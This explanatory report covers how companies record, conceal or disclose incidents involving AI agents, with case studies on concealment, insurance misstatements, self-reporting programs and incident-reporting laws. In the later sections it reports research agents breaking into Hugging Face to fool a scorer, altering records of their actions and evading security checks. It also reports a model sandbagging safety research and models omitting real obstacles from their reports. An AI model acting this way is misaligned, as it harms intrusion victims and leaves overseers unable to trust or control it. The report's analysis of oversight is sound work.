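### Deleting traces, or never recording them

American companies can generally delete records on a schedule until they have reason to expect a lawsuit. In March 2023, Judge James Donato found that Google had let employees' chats disappear after 24 hours unless the employees saved them, even though it had a duty to preserve evidence for its lawsuit with the game maker Epic. Donato later told the jury that it could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case, and the jury found for Epic.

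An ordinary deletion schedule can destroy evidence of an incident before anyone expects a lawsuit. OpenAI found its agent's intrusion into the Australian statistics service 54 days after it happened. If the company had deleted its traces after 30 days, it would have found nothing, and it would not have broken any duty to a victim it didn't know about.

Courts have already ordered an AI company to keep and produce records of what its models wrote. In the copyright case that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to stop deleting ChatGPT's output, including conversations that users had deleted. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.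 No court is known to have ordered a deployer to produce an agent's trace after an unauthorized action, but a deployer's lawyer could reasonably tell the company to expect such an order.

There is little evidence on what deployers record. In a late 2025 survey of more than 1,300 people by LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, 89% had some way to observe their agents, and 62% could trace individual steps. People who answer LangChain's surveys probably monitor their agents more closely than a business such as a hotel does. The figures also don't show how long anyone keeps the traces.

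No known public study or court record shows a deployer reducing its agents' logging for legal reasons. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because a company has no reason to announce such a decision. Lawyers who handle data breaches, for example, had discouraged written reports for some time before researchers interviewed them. Companies also have a reason to keep logs, since engineers need traces to work out why an agent failed. A company might well compromise by keeping detailed traces for only a few weeks.

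### Uber, Cruise and Google

In October 2016 hackers downloaded the names and driver's license numbers of about 600,000 people from Uber. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over a similar 2014 breach. According to the appeals court opinion in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff pressed the hackers to sign a nondisclosure agreement that described the hack as research. Uber paid them $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws. The breach stayed hidden for more than a year, until a new chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

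A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (March 2025)* (2025). The appeals court upheld the conviction and ruled that Uber could not make the hack lawful by authorizing it afterwards. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026).

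A company whose agent broke into someone else's server could similarly pay the owner to approve the access and stay silent. Its legal risk might be lower than Sullivan's, because there may be no felony to conceal if nobody intended the intrusion, and because most companies are not already under federal investigation.

Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, gave regulators an incomplete account of an October 2023 crash in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her more than 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator left out the dragging, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Employees had tried to play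 a video of the crash, but the part showing the dragging did not play. They sent the regulator a copy the same day, yet Cruise never corrected the report and left the dragging out again ten days later.

Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine and, according to Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*, a $1.5 million civil penalty. Its other losses were far larger. Fortune (2024) reported that California suspended Cruise's driverless license, its leaders left and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It is unclear how much of these losses resulted from the omission rather than the crash. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for later investigating itself and publishing the findings.

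In March 2018, Google found a flaw that had exposed the private data of nearly 500,000 users of its social network, Google+. There was no evidence that anyone had misused the data. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October and reported that Google had kept quiet because it feared regulators and damage to its reputation, according to Carrier Management (2022). Google's parent company, Alphabet, then lost more than $50 billion in market value (Claims Journal, *US Supreme Court Spurns Google Bid to Avoid Shareholder Lawsuit*, 2022). Shareholders sued over the silence, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay them $350 million.

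People know about these cases because the concealment failed, so they can't show how often it succeeds. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, tried to estimate this from share prices. A company's market value fell by about 0.7% when it disclosed an attack itself, and by about 3.6% when outsiders uncovered an attack it had withheld. The researchers think the second drop was larger because managers had mainly withheld the worse attacks, though investors may have been reacting to the concealment itself. They estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already see about a 40% chance that one happened.

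Companies can also settle with a victim on condition that neither side talks. *Sealed Settlement Agreements in Federal District Court* (Reagan et al., 2004) found a sealed agreement in only about one in 227 civil cases, but it could not count the settlements that were never filed in court, which are the majority. Confidential settlements hide the amount the victim accepted, which is the most useful number for an insurer trying to price the risk of AI agents.

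### A policy canceled over false answers

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a $1 million cyber policy to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. The company's application said that it required multi-factor authentication (MFA) for email, remote access and its servers. Travelers sued in July, alleging that the company used MFA only on its firewall, according to Reed Smith (2022). Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) described the suit as possibly one of the first of its kind. In August the two sides agreed to cancel the policy from its first day, so it covered no claims, according to Insurance Journal. As a result, no court decided whether the answers were false or whether anyone had meant to mislead.

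The hotel with the purchasing agent could face the same temptation. Its insurance costs $100 a year if it tells the insurer that a manager approves large orders, and $1,000 if it doesn't. Approvals cost $400 a year, so a hotel that uses them spends $500 in total. A hotel that lies about using them pays only the $100 premium, but it may lose its cover when it claims. Its expected loss without approvals is $800 a year. If the insurer discovers half of such lies after a loss, the hotel bears an average of $400 a year in uncovered losses, and its total is also $500. Lying is therefore cheaper if the insurer catches fewer than half of the liars who claim. An approval log that the hotel can't edit would make liars much easier to catch.

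### Hospitals and factories that report their own mistakes

Disclosure can also save money. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when their care had been unreasonable. Kachalia and colleagues compared the hospitals' claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the change, in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). The monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75, and total liability costs fell by about 59%.

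The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years. Kachalia and colleagues (2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programs with hospitals that did not. Claims or legal costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse.

Studdert and colleagues (2007) had predicted the opposite in *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients*. Their model assumed that many injured patients never sue, so telling them what happened would produce new claims. An earlier study of New York hospitals found that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Suppose careless treatment injures 1,000 patients, only 100 of them realize it, and 20 sue. If the hospital tells all 1,000, and its honesty cuts the share of informed patients who sue from 20% to 5%, it faces 50 lawsuits instead of 20. Michigan's results suggest that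 disclosure did not increase claims there, perhaps because seriously hurt patients usually know that something went wrong.

With agents, too, the effect of disclosure depends on whether the injured party already knows about the harm. A customer whose database an agent deleted already knows, so a quick explanation and a fair offer may well prevent a lawsuit. The owner of a server that an agent quietly entered may have no idea. If so, disclosure exposes the deployer to a claim it would otherwise never have faced. Michigan's experience is therefore a better guide to cases where an agent misuses access it was given than to cases where it breaks in.

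Pollution violations are a closer comparison to intrusions, because a leak or a missing permit may go unnoticed. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency has waived the punitive part of a fine when a company finds a violation through its own audits, reports it promptly and fixes it. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that companies reported under this policy with those that the agency found. The self-reported violations were typically minor and more often concerned paperwork.

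Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Lower penalties did lead to more reports, but inspectors still found most of the serious violations. This fits Arlen and Kraakman's argument that a company will report only if it faces a large enough penalty for staying silent and a real chance of being caught; at present, nobody inspects ordinary deployers' AI agents.

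### What OpenAI and Anthropic gained and lost

OpenAI had little chance to stay silent about the attack on Hugging Face, which had already announced it and found the name of an OpenAI server, but OpenAI could choose how much to say. In late July, when Hugging Face published a 23-page account, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post, according to Fortune (2026). On August 26, OpenAI published 37 pages. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis based on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

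OpenAI had asked for that analysis but limited it to July 7 to 13. This excluded the weeks when, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI's own report covered those weeks but omitted the exact instructions researchers had given the agents.

The disclosures won the company some goodwill. Forlini found many people praising its candor in early August, and METR called the release of transcripts an excellent precedent. They also helped the company's opponents. LASST's lawsuit a month later alleged the same numbers of agents that METR and Redwood had counted. The states' demands would probably have come anyway, because the hack was already public.

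Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that a company will report something it could have hidden. Two of the victims had not noticed anything, and Anthropic told them and the public within about a week of starting its search. But it did so while OpenAI was taking most of the criticism and every AI company could expect questions about its own tests. No claim against Anthropic over these incidents is publicly known, but none is known against Google either, which waited until a reporter asked. There are too few cases to tell whether early disclosure costs a company less than late disclosure.

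A small deployer that finds an intrusion in its logs has less to gain from praise than these companies do, and a lawsuit could ruin it.

### When the agent leaves things out

A deployer can also fail to report an incident because the agent concealed it. METR and Redwood found that the agents in OpenAI's test had already worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but expected the automatic scorer might reject them, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. According to Forlini, the agents also altered records of their actions, and one agent assigned much of this work to others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood found the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies and put less effort into avoiding people.

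OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. OpenAI had not applied them to this research. It was therefore unaware of the behavior partly by its own choice, even though it was not hiding anything.

Two later reports from OpenAI describe subtler omissions. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) found that the GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as making models more capable. Staff saw it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the same month, reported that in two tests OpenAI's newer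 models more often failed to mention real obstacles, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

Both reports show that an agent's own account of its work can be unreliable, though neither concerns break-ins or deleted data. A deployer that reads only the agent's summaries could honestly tell its insurer that nothing went wrong. To be useful as evidence, a trace has to come from separate software that records each action and that the agent can't edit.

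### Laws that require logs and reports

The main new laws cover few ordinary deployers.

| Law | Who must act | What the law requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, logging | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | December 2, 2027, for most listed uses; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | A report of serious incidents without undue delay | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
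| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A report of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A report of safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

The EU's logging duties were due to begin in August 2026, but lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The duties cover only high-risk systems, so they will not apply to the hotel's purchasing agent. Deployers must keep only the logs they control, and a business that runs its agent on a supplier's servers may control very few.

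Article 55 has a different gap. Its duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, as The Next Web points out, but OpenAI says an unreleased research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face's Clément Delangue wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, including what the engineers had asked for.

SB 53 covers some models that a developer uses only internally, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The deletion at PocketOS plainly wouldn't fit that description. The agents that altered their records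 might, although OpenAI could dispute the level of risk.

The 15 days to report start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so a victim who did not notice an intrusion would not learn of it from the state's files.

### Insurers, pilots and embedded assessors

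An insurer can ask for records that no law requires. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured investigation report before they settle a major claim. Cyber insurers had the same option for years, but Schwarcz and colleagues heard only isolated stories of insurers that made payment depend on a report. An insurer that requires reports when its competitors don't may lose customers to them. Insurers would be more likely to get these reports if several adopted the same requirement, or if the law kept the reports out of lawsuits.

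Schwarcz and colleagues propose letting companies investigate breaches without creating evidence against themselves, while requiring them to disclose specified facts about what happened. For an AI agent, those facts might include the trace, the permissions it had and any warnings the company received. Victims could still use these facts to prove their case, but the investigators' opinions and recommendations would stay private.

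US aviation rules protect people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to send confidential reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Trout and colleagues want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to run a similar database for AI, alongside mandatory disclosure of severe incidents.

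The aviation reporting system works partly because pilots mainly fear losing their licenses, and the regulator can promise not to take them. Deployers of AI agents mostly fear lawsuits from victims, and an agency running a database cannot waive a victim's right to sue. Anonymous reports could still warn other deployers that agents look for stray passwords. But victims could not use them to learn whom to sue, and because reporting is voluntary, insurers could not use them to calculate how often incidents occur.

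The largest AI companies have started to embed outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

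Embedded assessors make it harder for a company to hide what it knows, because someone it doesn't employ may know it too. The redaction terms don't settle whether the public would learn a victim's name or the details needed for a claim, and it is too early to tell how either company will use them. Assessors also depend on the company's traces, so they can't recover what nobody recorded. The thousands of ordinary businesses that deploy agents have no such arrangement, and an insurer's questionnaire may be their only outside check.
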